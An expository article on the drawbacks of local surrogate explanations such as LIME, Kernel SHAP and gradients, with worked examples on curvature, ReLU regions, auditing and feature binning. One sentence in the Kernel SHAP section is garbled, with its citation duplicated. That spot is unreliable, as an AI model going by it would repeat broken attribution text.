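# Drawbacks of local surrogate explanations: refitting for every region, and explaining change with first-order, discretised approximations

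## How a local surrogate explanation is made

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model, usually a short linear equation, that approximates a complex machine-learning model near one input. Someone who cannot interpret the complex model takes the simple model's coefficients as an explanation of the complex model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the complex model's inputs and outputs, whatever its internal design.

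A local surrogate fits only near the chosen input, so every new region of inputs needs a new fit. A linear surrogate also gives each feature one constant effect, which describes poorly how the output changes with the inputs.

### Why the approximation is local

The complex model, written f, is a black-box model. Anyone with access can submit an input, which is called a query, and record the output, but the model has too many parts to read directly. It might be a neural network or a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees.

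People often want to understand f one output at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of a single message put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Explaining one message was enough to raise the suspicion that the classifier had learned quirks of the dataset, without describing the whole classifier.

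An alternative is a global surrogate, one simple model fitted to the outputs of f over the whole input space. As Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, a global surrogate that reproduced f closely everywhere would also do so near any particular input. They used local surrogates because accurate, readable global ones are hard to find when f is complex. A short section of a curve can look almost straight even if the whole curve bends a great deal, and local surrogates rely on this. Fidelity, meaning how closely a surrogate reproduces the outputs of f in a given region, is therefore easier to achieve in a small region. A regional surrogate falls between local and global, using a set of simple models that each cover a stated part of the input space.

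### LIME step by step

LIME first translates the input x into a form that a person can understand. For a text, the translation x′ is a list of ones and zeros that mark which words are present, even if f works on numerical codes that people can't interpret. For an image, each entry of x′ stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes perturbed copies of x′ by setting a random number of randomly chosen entries to zero. Each copy z′ corresponds to an actual input z, such as the original sentence with three words missing.

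LIME then queries f with every z and records f(z). The user chooses the number of samples, N; Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 per explanation in their simulated experiments. On a laptop of the time, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds, while explaining one output of an image network took about ten minutes.

The samples do not count equally. LIME gives each one a weight that shrinks with its distance from x:

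πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance measure (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images), and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. A sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a sample at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

With the weighted samples in hand, LIME looks for the simple model that best reproduces the recorded outputs. The objective is

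ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where ξ(x) is the resulting explanation, G is the class of admissible simple models and g is one candidate from that class. In the usual version g is linear, g(z′) = w · z′, with one weight in w for each word or patch. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, as a weighted sum of squared errors over all the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

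Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit K on the number of non-zero weights, and make the penalty infinite for any g that exceeds it. Searching every set of K features would take too long, so LIME first picks K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K features by least squares.

The last step is to read the coefficients. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives a small example in which f is a deep decision tree that classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate. The comment is "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", and f gives it a 0.99 probability of being spam. Removing "Christmas" leaves the probability at 0.99, and the resulting sample gets a weight of 0.86 because six of the seven tokens remain (the chapter uses the share of remaining tokens as the weight, a simpler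 rule than the exponential one). Removing "Christmas", "my" and "channel!" lowers the probability to 0.17, and that sample gets a weight of 0.57. In all the variations that the chapter lists, the output depends only on whether "channel!" is present, and the fitted model gives that word a coefficient of 6.18 and the other words shown a coefficient of zero. A coefficient that large cannot be a change in probability, so the software presumably fitted the model on another scale, such as log-odds.

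For tables of numbers, according to Molnar, LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation. The samples therefore spread around the centre of the training data, and only the weights make the fit local. By default, the Python implementation sorts each continuous feature into quartile bins before fitting. It sets the bandwidth to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 3 on the normalised scale for a table of 16 columns. Molnar knows of no good way to choose the bandwidth and considers this the method's biggest problem. He fits three surrogates to a one-feature model at x = 1.6, each with a different bandwidth, and the results do not show whether the feature's local effect is negative, positive or absent.

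Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten words for any one product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words for both kinds of model on both datasets. This is good evidence that LIME finds the words behind an individual output. They did not test the size of the weights, or whether the weights for one review would carry over to another.

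### A worked example with one feature

A model with a single feature is enough to show both what a local fit gets right and where it stops. Let f(x) = x², and replace LIME's fading weights with a plain window: every point between a − h and a + h has weight 1, and every point outside has weight 0. Here a is the input under explanation, and h does the work of the bandwidth. The least-squares line on this window is

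g(x) = 2ax − a² + h²/3

To derive it, we set x = a + t, where t runs from −h to h. Then f(x) = a² + 2at + t². The first two terms form a straight line, so the fit can match them exactly. The last term, t², is symmetric around the centre of the window, so tilting the line does not help to match it. The best fit therefore adds the average of t² over the window, which is h²/3. Substituting t = x − a gives the formula.

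If a = 1 and h = 1, the window runs from 0 to 2 and the line is g(x) = 2x − 0.67. The line differs from f by 0.33 at the centre and by 0.67 at the two ends, and it accounts for about 94% of the variation of f inside the window. By the usual standards this explanation is faithful. It is also easy to read, because the slope means that the output rises by two when x rises by one.

At x = 3 the same line predicts 5.33, while f is 9. A new fit at a = 3 corrects the error there, but its slope is 6 instead of 2. Each line fits f well within its own window, but someone who has seen only the line at a = 1 cannot predict the line at a = 3, because a slope of 2 doesn't show how quickly the slope is growing.

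### Kernel SHAP, gradients and Anchors

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, amount to fitting a linear model to f in some neighbourhood of x, and that they differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They qualify this for LIME, because a surrogate whose inputs are ones and zeros does not, strictly speaking, approximate an f whose inputs are continuous. Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that researchers report choices such as the neighbourhood and error measure alongside the explanation, since every method in this family involves them.

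Kernel SHAP is the closest relative. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's regression on switched-off features and changed the weights. The surrogate is

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where M is the number of features and each φᵢ is an attribution, a number assigned to a feature as its share in one output. Lundberg and Lee required the attributions, together with the base value φ₀, to add up exactly to f(x). They also required a missing feature to receive nothing, and a feature's attribution never to fall when a change in the model increases that feature's contribution. Only one set of numbers meets these conditions: the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Regression recovers them if the complexity penalty is zero and a sample that keeps k of the M features has the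 weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

with C(M, k) for the number of ways to choose k features out of M.

LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb and Kernel SHAP derives them from these conditions, which *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, a paper from 2020, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020)

 identifies as the main difference between the two methods. The weights have a curious consequence. With four features, samples that keep one feature and samples that keep three both have weight 0.25, while samples that keep two have 0.125. An input that has lost nearly everything about x therefore counts as much as one that has lost a single feature, and "local" means something looser than it does in LIME.

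Gradient methods shrink the neighbourhood to a point. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates an image classifier's score for a class by its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight line whose slope is the derivative at the given image. The size of the derivative at each pixel forms a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would move the score most. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which takes far less computation than thousands of queries but requires access to the network's internals. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the derivative is 2, the same slope as the window fit. Ribeiro and colleagues object that gradients are hard to interpret when a classifier is very confident, because the gradient of the probability is then close to zero.

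*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the linear equation with an if-then rule. A rule is an anchor if x satisfies it and f gives the same output as for x on at least a share τ of the perturbed inputs that satisfy it. The paper sets τ at 0.95. The search looks for the anchor with the largest coverage. Coverage generally means the share of inputs for which an explanation holds within a stated tolerance, and here it is the probability that a perturbed input satisfies the rule.

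A fault in LIME motivated Anchors. In one sentence that contained "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive influence on the predicted sentiment, and a reader might wrongly apply that to a sentence with "not good", where the influence is negative. The effect of "not" depends on the word that follows, which is an example of an interaction between features. The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, predict positive" captures this interaction and includes the condition under which it applies, although the 95% refers to perturbed sentences and real ones may differ. However, a rule gives no rate of change. If a model labelled x "high" whenever x² exceeds 4, then "x is above 2" would be an anchor for x = 3, but it wouldn't show how fast x² grows.

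### The two drawbacks in their early form

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published the same year as LIME, Lipton (2016) warned that local explanations have limited reach. He wrote that a saliency map may look very different after a move of a single pixel, whereas a linear model's coefficients describe the relation between inputs and outputs everywhere. He ran no experiment to measure how often maps change this abruptly. His warning applies less strongly to LIME, which averages over a neighbourhood and so smooths out some of the abrupt changes seen in a derivative at a point. Averaging does not remove the problem, however, as the slopes of 2 and 6 for x² show.

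Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. For anyone who wanted a view of the whole model, they proposed showing a small, varied selection of explained inputs. This gives the reader fewer explanations to study but does not reduce computation, because the selection procedure first explains every input in the pool. Explaining 1,000 inputs at 5,000 samples each would take five million queries. The narrow reach of an explanation may not matter to someone who asks only about one decision, such as a patient with one diagnosis.

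The second drawback is that LIME with a linear surrogate and the gradient are both first-order explanations, which give each feature one constant effect and so leave out curvature and interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested that the software estimate the fidelity on the samples and show it to the user. This estimate can reveal a bad fit inside the neighbourhood, but it would not have revealed a problem in the x² example, where the line fitted its window well.

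Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment from medical statistics. In the Cox proportional hazards model, a patient's features x₁ to x_d multiply the baseline risk of an event by

f(x) = exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d)

A linear method could return 1 + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, which is accurate when b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d is close to zero. With one feature and b = 1, the approximation at x = 0.1 is 1.10, against a true value of 1.11. At x = 3 it is 4, against a true value of about 20. Refitting at x = 3 would give a much steeper line, but it still would not show the simplest fact about the model, which is that the relationship is exponential, so each extra unit of x multiplies the risk by the same factor. Crabbe and colleagues used this example to motivate Symbolic Pursuit, their method for fitting one formula to f over the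 whole input space.

The example is somewhat too favourable to their argument, because a linear surrogate fitted to the logarithm of f would recover every coefficient exactly and hold for all patients. But this requires knowing which transformation makes f linear, and someone who can only query a black box does not usually know that in advance.

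## Why each region needs its own fit: the mathematics

A line fitted to x² at x = 1 fits poorly at x = 3 because the slope of x² changes between the two points. The number of lines needed to approximate a function depends on how quickly its slope changes and how much error a reader will accept, and it can grow very fast with the number of features.

### How far one line can reach

Suppose that f has one feature and that its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, never exceeds M in absolute size. Then on any interval of width w, some straight line g stays within

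Mw²/16

of f at every point. To derive this, let a be the centre of the interval and h = w/2, and draw g through two points of the curve, at a − h/√2 and a + h/√2. The standard error formula for a line through two points of a curve says that at x = a + t

f(x) − g(x) = ½ · f″(c) · (t² − h²/2)

for some point c in the interval. As t runs from −h to h, the bracket stays between −h²/2 and h²/2. The error is therefore at most ½ · M · h²/2 = Mh²/4, which is Mw²/16.

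For x² the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the bound is w²/8, and no line has a smaller maximum error. At distance t from the centre of the window, the curve lies t² above its tangent at the centre, so the gap rises from 0 to h² at both ends, where h = w/2. Tilting the line brings it closer to the curve at one end and further away at the other, so the best line is parallel to the tangent and h²/2 above it. Its maximum error is h²/2 = w²/8, which is 0.5 on the window from 0 to 2. The least-squares line on the same window erred by up to 0.67 because least squares minimises the average squared error, not the largest error.

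Fitting x² on the whole interval from 0 to 4 with an error of at most 0.125 requires w²/8 ≤ 0.125, which gives w ≤ 1. The fit therefore needs a minimum of four lines, with slopes 1, 3, 5 and 7. A tolerance four times as strict halves the permitted width and doubles the number of lines to eight.

### From one feature to five

With several features, the errors add up. Let f(x) = x₁² + … + x₅², where each feature runs from 0 to 4, and divide the input space into equal cubes of side w. The errors from all five features peak together at the corners of a cube, so the best linear fit on a cube has a maximum error of 5w²/8. Keeping this within 0.125 requires w ≤ 0.447, so nine cubes along each feature and 9⁵ = 59,049 fits. With ten squared features, the same tolerance requires 13 cubes along each feature, or about 138 billion fits.

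Other shapes can cover the input space with fewer regions than cubes, but the method would still need thousands of fits. Along any straight segment, f is a parabola with second derivative 2, so by the one-feature result a single linear fit can meet the tolerance only if the segment is no longer than 1. A convex region (one without dents or holes) contains the segment between any two of its points, so if one fit meets the tolerance throughout the region, no two of its points are more than 1 apart. In five dimensions, such a region has a volume of at most 0.164, the volume of a ball with diameter 1. The input space has a volume of 4⁵ = 1,024, so filling it takes more than 6,200 convex regions, whatever their shapes.

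### When the real number is far smaller

These counts assume that the surrogate ignores all structure in f. The five-feature function is a sum of one-feature curves, and nine lines reproduce each curve within 0.025, for a total of 45 lines. Adding one line from each feature gives a fit for any of the 59,049 cubes, so a reader who knows that f has no interactions can replace the separate fits with five tables of nine lines each.

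Interactions don't always prevent such a saving. In the function (x₁ + … + x₅)², every pair of features interacts, and a grid of cubes at the same tolerance would need 20⁵, or 3.2 million, fits. But the function depends only on the sum of the features, which runs from 0 to 20, so 20 fits are enough, one for each strip of width 1 in that sum.

A function with uneven curvature can also need fewer lines than the bound suggests. The bound uses the largest second derivative anywhere in the range, which is about 55 for the exponential function from 0 to 4. With equal intervals of the width the bound permits, covering that range takes 21 lines. Ten are enough if the intervals are wide where the curve is flat and narrow where it is steep.

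Finally, the inputs that occur in practice may occupy only a small part of the space. If the five features always had equal values, every input would lie on the diagonal of the large cube, and nine of the 59,049 small cubes would contain all of them. Real features are rarely so closely related, but features such as height and weight tend to rise together, so many combinations never occur.

Using any of this structure requires knowing about it in advance, as with the logarithm in the Cox example. LIME fits each input separately, so it does not search for such structure.

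### What a slope reveals when the curvature is unknown

The bound also depends on M, which a LIME explanation does not include. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much an explanation reveals without it. They start with the set of functions that f could be, given what the reader already knows, and remove those that differ from f at the explained input x₀. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining set to one with lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels.

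By this definition, the gradient at x₀ is uninformative if f could be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1. The proof takes a function that matches some random labels as well as possible and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ until its gradient at x₀ equals that of f. The neighbourhood contains none of the labelled points, so the altered function matches the labels as well as before. The same problem arises with the nearly straight function 2x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x), which stays within 0.001 of 2x but has a slope of 12 at zero.

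LIME would work on this particular function, because a fit over a wide enough neighbourhood averages out the ripple and gives a slope close to 2. Günther and colleagues expect their results to apply to smoothed gradients only when the smoothing covers a small neighbourhood.

For gradient explanations to be informative, there must be a limit on how fast the gradient changes, not just on its size. The constant that sets this limit plays the same role as M. Once M is known, the slope at x₀ gives information about other inputs, because the tangent line's error at distance r is at most Mr²/2. For x² and a tolerance of 0.125, the tangent is accurate enough up to a distance of 0.35 on either side. Alternatively, whoever supplies the explanation can state a radius within which the gradient changes slowly. Günther and colleagues prove that this also makes the explanation informative if the size of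 the gradient has a known limit.

They conclude that local explanations without such assurances are meaningless for auditing and regulation. The theorems support this only for a reader who wants to learn about other inputs, because the definition measures nothing else. If f is a sum of one-feature decision trees, the Shapley values recover each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly, relative to its average. Yet one of their own results classes these values as uninformative when the trees can be arbitrarily deep, because the values do not constrain f elsewhere. That would not matter to a loan applicant who wants only the breakdown of one decision. The definition also accepts any reduction in complexity, however small, so an "informative" explanation may still reveal almost nothing.

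### ReLU networks: exact lines, many regions

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear except at kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. With one input x, for example, the network max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, x − 1) has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 3 above 1. A line fits this network exactly between kinks, but the bound Mw²/16 does not apply across a kink because the second derivative does not exist there.

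Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, compute these exact lines with a method called OpenBox. For a given input, OpenBox records which linear piece each hidden neuron is using. With those pieces fixed, every layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so combining the layers gives one linear function from the input to the class scores. The network then converts the scores into probabilities, so the log-odds between two classes are exactly linear in the input, although the probabilities are not.

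OpenBox needs access to the network's weights, but it uses no perturbed samples or bandwidth, so it has no sampling error. It assigns the same linear function to every input with the same pattern of neuron states and generally assigns a different one to an input with another pattern, so each region still needs its own explanation.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, count the regions. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern, and it is always convex. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and for boundaries in general position the number of regions is

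C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

With 100 neurons, this gives 5,051 regions for two inputs and about 79 million for five. Both are tiny fractions of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

In deeper networks the boundaries bend, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average is much lower. For random weights whose gradients and thresholds meet certain conditions, the expected number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

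(T · N)ⁿ / n!

where N is the number of neurons and T is a constant. The bound does not depend on depth. In the one-input case, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) gives a simple rule, which is that the average number of regions in an interval is proportional to the number of neurons times the interval's length.

The theorem does not guarantee that T stays moderate as training changes the weights, so Hanin and Rolnick tested this experimentally. They trained networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started at about N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. Over 20 rounds of training, it dipped slightly and recovered, and it never grew exponentially.

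"Surprisingly few" applies to slices of the input space and to networks with few inputs. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of all possible activation patterns for N neurons. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a single layer of 60 neurons in general position divides the space of images into 2⁶⁰ regions. That is more than a quintillion, though nearly all of them contain no image that anyone would submit.

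For explanations, the density of regions near the data matters more than the total number of regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines a measure of this density by averaging over the data distribution. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) gives upper limits on the number of regions in a small sphere around each data point. These limits tended to fall during the first several rounds of training and rise afterwards. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) identifies a region around each input where the linear approximation is provably stable, and trains the network to expand it. Because this method works through training, it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

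A reader who accepts some error can also merge many regions, and so may need fewer fits than there are regions. For example, a ReLU network that follows x² from 0 to 4 in 40 equal pieces needs 40 lines for an exact description, but four lines reproduce it to within about 0.13 because neighbouring pieces have nearly the same slope.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues state the limit on any single explanation as a theorem. Let G be the class of simple models and ℓ a loss, such as the absolute difference between f and g. Define the distance from f to G as the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over the whole input space 𝒳:

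d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x in 𝒳 of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

If an explanation g* has a loss below some small ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, then according to the theorem there is always another neighbourhood of x₀ in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof takes the second neighbourhood to be the straight segment from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest loss. That loss can't be lower than the largest loss of the best model in G. If f is x² on the interval from 0 to 4 and G is the set of straight lines, the distance from f to G is 4²/8 = 2. The line fitted at x = 1, 2x − 0.67, has its largest error at x = 4, where it predicts 7.33 and f is 16. The theorem gives a maximum error of at least 2 on the segment from 1 to 4, and the actual maximum is 8.67.

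Han and colleagues assume nothing about the type of model or data, so their result is weak. The second "neighbourhood" may stretch across the entire input space, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails close to x₀. It also does not establish how many neighbourhoods a set of explanations would have to cover, or how much of the segment has a large error. If f belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem is vacuous. The theorem amounts to the claim that if no simple model approximates f everywhere, no explanation does either. The curvature bound is more useful in practice because it shows how soon a fit fails.

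An experiment by Han and colleagues shows that the choice of neighbourhood also matters for real data. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained its output for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they replaced features with zero, LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best methods. When they added random noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. A ranking that is accurate for removing features may therefore be less reliable for small changes to them.

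### Why small regions are hard to check

Small regions cause a further problem if the reader does not trust whoever supplies the explanations. For example, a company that screens job applicants could make up explanations that look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data an outside auditor would need to catch this.

Here f assigns one of two labels. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should imitate f inside that region. The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the data, with their labels and explanations, but can't choose further inputs to test. From these it must estimate the fraction of explanations that are bad. An explanation is bad if its classifier disagrees with f on at least a fraction γ of the data in its region. The key quantity is λ, the fraction of the data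 in the smallest region.

The theorem holds for any auditor and, apart from some degenerate cases, for any data distribution. It says that there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two allowed error margins, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, the required amount of data grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem assumes that both margins are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3, and that λ is smaller than the square of one of the margins.

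The auditor can only check an explanation against other inputs that fall in the same region. If the smallest region holds one millionth of the data and the auditor has 10,000 inputs, the expected number in that region is 0.01. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that pooling weak evidence from many regions can't solve this in general, by constructing classifiers for which a handful of points in a region carries no information about whether its explanation is good. Conversely, they prove that an amount of data proportional to 1/λ is enough if the other settings stay fixed. The auditor splits the inputs into two groups and uses the second to check the explanations of the first.

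How small λ becomes depends on d, the number of features. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and f gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. If a linear explanation applies in a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either it mislabels at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. Since the outer sphere holds a third of the data, covering it with balls that each have an accurate linear explanation would take at least 3¹⁸ balls, about 387 million.

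As with the squared features, a surrogate with the right structure avoids the difficulty. With distance from the centre as its only feature, it could classify every input using two thresholds.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg infer that groups of users without access to the model can never audit its explanations. This goes further than their theorem, which proves only that some classifiers are hard cases. They did not measure λ for explanations in actual use. They base their claim that it is tiny on the spheres and on the observation that a saliency map for one image would hardly apply to another. They accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. The theorem does not cover Shapley methods, because these do not specify a region. An auditor who could query f freely could test points inside a region directly, so they recommend giving auditors more access to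 the model.

### The cost in queries

The number of fits also determines the amount of computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples per explanation when they timed LIME on a random forest. At that rate, 10,000 explanations take 50 million queries. Running them one after another takes about 14 hours if each query takes a millisecond, and more than a year and a half if each takes a second. Because the samples are independent, many processors can share the work, which shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

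LIME makes a separate fit for each input, even when the function has no curvature. For x² between 0 and 4, four lines would approximate the function at 10,000 inputs within the tolerance used above, but LIME would still make 10,000 fits because it doesn't determine where each fit stops being valid. Some later methods share fits between inputs.

Another approach is to reduce the computation each fit needs. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out in *Green LIME* that the model has to evaluate all of LIME's samples, but many land so far from the explained input that their weight is close to zero and they barely affect the regression. Green LIME chooses samples by D-optimal design, a statistical technique that places them where they determine the coefficients most precisely. With one feature, the best design uses two positions, at equal distances on either side of the input. Querying the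 same position twice would return the same output, so the method scatters the remaining samples closely around these positions.

Stadler and colleagues tested this on a polynomial with one feature. They explained each of 11 inputs 100 times with both methods, using 10 samples per fit. Green LIME had the lower average weighted error at ten of the inputs, by between almost nothing and about 21%. At the other input, on the edge of the range, its error was about 35% higher than LIME's. This small test on a smooth function doesn't show how much the design would save with dozens of features. It also relied on well-chosen bandwidths, found by running LIME repeatedly, which Stadler and colleagues acknowledge would be impractical when queries are costly.

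Even if ten samples were always enough, 10,000 explanations would still need 10,000 fits, at a total of 100,000 queries. A sampling design changes how precisely each line is estimated, whereas the number of lines depends on the shape of f and the tolerance. With x² this is easy to see. Two queries, at a − h and a + h, give the slope exactly:

[(a + h)² − (a − h)²] / 2h = 2a

No design could use fewer than two queries per fit, but the two around a = 1 give only the slope there, which is 2. Finding the slope of 6 at a = 3 takes two more. Stadler and colleagues suggest, as an extension, designs that serve several inputs jointly. Neighbouring fits could then share queries, but each input would still get its own line.

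## What binning features does to an explanation

The lines fitted to x² in the previous sections used the actual value of x. For tabular data, LIME by default discretises each continuous feature into bins, and the surrogate's only input for that feature is whether a sample falls in the same bin as the explained input. The coefficients are therefore not slopes, even if f is a straight line.

### From numbers to ones and zeros

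LIME divides each continuous feature into four bins at its quartiles, the three values that split the training data into four equal groups. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, for every feature of every sample, LIME then picks one of the four bins with equal probability and draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin. The black-box model f receives these values. The surrogate receives a one for each feature that falls in the same bin as in the explained input, and a zero for every other feature.

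Suppose that f(x) = x² and the data are spread evenly from 0 to 4, so the quartiles are 1, 2 and 3. With one feature, the surrogate can return only two values, one for samples in the same bin as the explained input and one for all other samples. Least squares sets each value to the average output of its group, and the coefficient is the difference between the two averages. If the samples are also spread evenly within each bin, the coefficients are as follows.

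| Bin of the explained input | Average of f inside the bin | Average of f outside it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 7.00 | −6.67 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.33 | 6.33 | −4.00 |
| 2 to 3 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 to 4 | 12.33 | 3.00 | 9.33 |

Binning gives all inputs in the same bin the same coefficient, even when the output varies widely among them. The inputs 2.01 and 2.99 both get the coefficient 1.33, although f rises from 4.04 to 8.94 between them. A small step across a bin edge can change the coefficient sharply. Between 1.99 and 2.01, f changes by only 0.08, but the coefficient jumps from −4 to 1.33.

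The surrogate also does not distinguish between leaving the bin upward and leaving it downward. For an input of 1.5, it predicts 6.33 everywhere outside the bin, whereas f is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 12.25 at x = 3.5. The coefficient of −4 is correct as a comparison, because outputs in this bin average four lower than outputs elsewhere. But f increases over the whole range, so anyone who takes the coefficient as the effect of raising x gets the sign wrong.

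### What LIME returns for a linear model

If f is already linear, a linear explanation should be able to reproduce it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns in this case. Let

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d

They assume that the samples of feature j follow a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σ, that the bin edges are exact quantiles of this distribution, and that there is no complexity penalty. A sample z gets the weight exp(−‖z − x‖² / 2ν²), where ‖z − x‖ is its distance from the explained input x and ν is the bandwidth. The weighted samples of feature j then follow a normal distribution with mean and variance

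μ̃ⱼ = (ν²μⱼ + σ²xⱼ) / (ν² + σ²)  and  σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

The mean μ̃ⱼ lies between the centre of the data and the explained input, and a smaller bandwidth moves it closer to the input. According to their Theorem 3.1, the coefficient of feature j approaches the following value as the number of samples grows:

βⱼ = −bⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

If q₋ and q₊ are the edges of the bin that contains xⱼ, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

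αⱼ = Φ((q₊ − μ̃ⱼ)/σ̃) − Φ((q₋ − μ̃ⱼ)/σ̃)

θⱼ = (σ̃/√(2π)) · [exp(−(q₊ − μ̃ⱼ)²/2σ̃²) − exp(−(q₋ − μ̃ⱼ)²/2σ̃²)]

The term αⱼ is the share of the total weight that falls inside the bin. The term θⱼ depends on where the bin lies relative to μ̃ⱼ and is zero if both edges are equally far from it.

The formula has a simpler reading. The weighted average of feature j is μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ inside the bin and μ̃ⱼ + θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) outside it. Subtracting the second from the first gives −θⱼ/[αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)], so the theorem amounts to

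βⱼ = bⱼ × (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it)

This is the same calculation as in the table for x², with weights added.

βⱼ is proportional to bⱼ, the gradient of f with respect to feature j, so a feature that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so repeated runs agree when there are enough samples. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, where LIME gave the eight unused features coefficients close to zero. The formula also roughly predicted LIME's coefficients for a non-linear model of Boston house prices.

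However, the factor that multiplies bⱼ varies from feature to feature. In the same test, the two features had slopes of equal size but coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. A user who ranked features by coefficient would conclude that x₁ matters almost three times as much as x₂. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against giving much weight to the coefficients' size.

The surrogate also generally fails to match f at the explained input. Its prediction there equals the value of f at a different point, where each feature has its average value inside the bin. The surrogate matches f at the input only if the input lies at those averages or the errors of different features cancel. Taking more samples does not remove this error.

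### How a feature can vanish

The coefficient βⱼ is zero whenever θⱼ is zero, however large the slope bⱼ. Take a standard normal feature, an explained input of 0.6 and f(x) = 10x. The quartiles are −0.674, 0 and 0.674, so the input lies in the bin from 0 to 0.674. The weighted samples have their centre at

μ̃ = 0.6 / (1 + ν²)

The coefficient is zero if this centre is at the middle of the bin, 0.337, which requires ν² = 0.6/0.337 − 1 = 0.78, or a bandwidth of about 0.88. The samples inside and outside the bin then have the same average, so comparing them shows no effect.

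| Bandwidth ν | Centre of the weighted samples | Coefficient (true slope 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −2.5 |
| 0.88 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
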